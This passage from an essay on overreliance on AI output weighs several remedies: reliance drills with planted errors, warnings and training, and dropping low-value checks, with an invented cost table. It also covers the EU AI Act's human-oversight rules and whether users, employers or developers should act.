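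That result is attractive because most remedies take more time. But 13 people is a very small sample, and experienced analysts may gain less because they already know where to look. People could also come to rely on the assistant's choice of evidence. If it never suggests checking the one record that reveals an attack, they may make an error of omission without having seen any wrong advice.

Hints are most useful to someone who wants to learn. The man with the text from his bank wants to know whether he is about to lose $900, and if a chatbot replied "What do you notice about the link?", he might just ask another one. A better reply might give an opinion and tell him to call the number on his card before doing anything. It would be as quick to read, and the call would protect him if the opinion was wrong. None of these trials tested whether people would follow such advice, or keep following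 it after the chatbot had been right forty times.

### Planted errors and reliance drills

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for people who use AI, called a reliance drill. An organization secretly puts a mistake into an AI's output and sees whether the user catches it. For example, a clinic where doctors send AI-drafted replies to patients could put a mistake in a draft, then block the email if the doctor approves it.

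Hunter and colleagues report no trial of their proposal. Researchers have planted errors to measure overreliance, as Bono did with security analysts, but this does not show that regular drills reduce it. Phishing exercises are a discouraging precedent, since the healthcare employees studied by Ho and colleagues gained little from phishing training. Drills with planted errors might work better, because people tend to miss things they seldom see and the drills would show them errors more often. But no one has yet shown that such drills reduce errors or preserve skill.

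Planting errors could still be worth doing to measure whether staff are checking, because approval rates alone don't show this. If 50 people each face four planted errors and together miss 46% of them, the employer can estimate the true miss rate to within about seven points.

The same four errors are a weak test of any one person. Someone who catches 80% of errors has a 59% chance of missing at least one of four, so an employer who disciplines everyone who fails a drill will punish many careful people. A failed drill also doesn't prove overreliance, because the person might have made the same mistake without the AI. To find out, the employer would have to give the same cases to similar staff with no AI, as Bono did.

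Drills can do harm too. A planted medical error could reach a patient, and Hunter and colleagues would rule out live drills in nuclear command. They also warn that staff may become anxious, distrust good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

### Training and warnings

Warnings that an AI can make mistakes are easy to add, which may be why they are so common. They are meant to make people doubt an answer enough to check it, but people can know that an AI makes mistakes and still not check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI systems that give advice for companies and other institutions, separates doubting an answer from checking it and from relying on it. Most of the studies reviewed measured reliance, and few directly measured doubt or checking, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations,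 Researchers Say*. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

Skitka's cockpit experiments suggest that the second is common, since telling students to verify every prompt made no difference. Explicitly teaching them about the two kinds of error did reduce errors of commission. This is one of the better results for training, but the students used the skill immediately, whereas a company would need it to last until the next course.

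Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about biases in advance. A prompt appears when people need it, so they don't have to remember a lesson on a busy morning. But people may learn to click through a prompt without reading it if they see it fifty times a day.

Training may work better if people see the AI fail, since feedback after each chat helped participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. An employer could show staff the AI's real mistakes from the previous month, grouped by type of task, so they learn where to be suspicious. Some evidence suggests this kind of training reduces errors in the short term. The studies here don't show that it preserves people's ability to work without AI, which probably requires practising without it.

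### Removing checks that add little

The last remedy is to stop asking people to check everything. If a check rarely finds a mistake, people will do it badly, and their time may be more useful elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, automatically closes emails that its AI has cleared.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 1,000 AI answers. Of these, 950 are routine and contain ten errors that each take ten minutes to fix later. The other 50 are important and contain two errors that each take 30 hours to fix. A quick look catches 30% of errors, and a 12-minute check catches 90%.

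| How the reviewer spends ten hours (all numbers invented) | Errors that get through | Time lost to those errors |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds on every answer | About 8 | 43 hours |
| 12 minutes on each important answer, none on the rest | About 10 | 8 hours |

The second plan lets more errors through, but they do far less harm. An organization that counts errors without weighing their harm would choose the wrong plan.

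The plan depends on sorting the answers correctly. In security or fraud, an attacker will try to make an attack look routine, so someone should still check a random sample of the unreviewed answers. The organization also has to spend the saved time on checking, and Bono did not test what a real team would do with it. This remedy has been shown to save effort, but whether it reduces harm depends on how people use that time.

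It may also be the worst of the seven for skill, because junior staff learn from routine cases. A team that automates these cases could set some aside for juniors to judge without AI and have a senior colleague review the results. That would take some of the time saved, which an employer could count as training.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The supplier must enable the people overseeing such a system to remain aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced" (quoted in Hunter et al.). It must also enable them to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

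These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

One criticism of Article 14's awareness requirement is that awareness doesn't produce checking, as with the analysts in Bono's trial, who knew the AI's error rates. A supplier could try to satisfy the requirement with a paragraph in the manual, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

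The requirement has some use, because people can't act on a doubt if they lack the authority to overrule the system, and the Act deals with that directly. For AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who can see that the first has approved a match may simply agree.

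Regulators could make the awareness rule more demanding by asking for evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Results from reliance drills, compared with how similar people do without the AI, would be much better evidence than a record that everyone had read a warning.

### Who should act

Much practical advice makes the user responsible for checking. Law firms tell their lawyers to verify everything, and Anthropic advises people to keep questioning its chatbot. Hunter and colleagues place more of the responsibility on employers, who decide how staff use AI and can run drills. They argue that employers have reasons to act, such as cheaper insurance and a better reputation.

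*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that fixes aimed at users, including shorter use and an AI that asks guiding questions, may help "at the margins" but are only "band-aids". Liu and colleagues compare today's chatbots with a good mentor, who cares whether a student learns and so eventually holds back if the student keeps asking for solutions. A chatbot keeps answering, however often it is asked. They want developers to build AI that is also designed to support what people can do without it.

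Their argument has some force. If using AI makes unaided work feel harder, as they suggest, then people who have lost the habit of effort will need the most willpower to follow advice to use it less. They also expect students with fewer academic resources to be the most vulnerable. In trials of remedies, changing what people see or must do has generally worked better than telling them to be careful, which supports the argument on a related point.

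But Liu and colleagues did not test any of the fixes they call marginal, nor an AI built for long-term competence. They also list AI that asks guiding questions as an open question worth studying, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing it as a band-aid. The Turkish tutor, the closest example of such an AI in a trial with a real exam, only prevented harm. A system that followed a student for a year and adjusted its help might do more, but this is unproven.

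Developers also have a commercial reason not to build it. People tend to prefer designs that make them work less, and a student whose chatbot withholds the answer can open another one. A school can choose a tutor that gives hints and hold its exams without AI, so schools are better placed than chatbot companies to protect learning. Employers are similarly well placed to reduce the AI errors their staff accept, since they choose the tools, can measure what staff miss, and often bear the consequences. They have less reason to preserve workers' skills, because workers may take those skills to another company.

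The man with the bank text has no school or employer to set up checks for him, so he depends on his own habits and the chatbot's design. For people like him, Liu and colleagues are probably right that developers need to do more. A useful start would be a chatbot that includes instructions for checking its answer whenever a mistake could cost him money.
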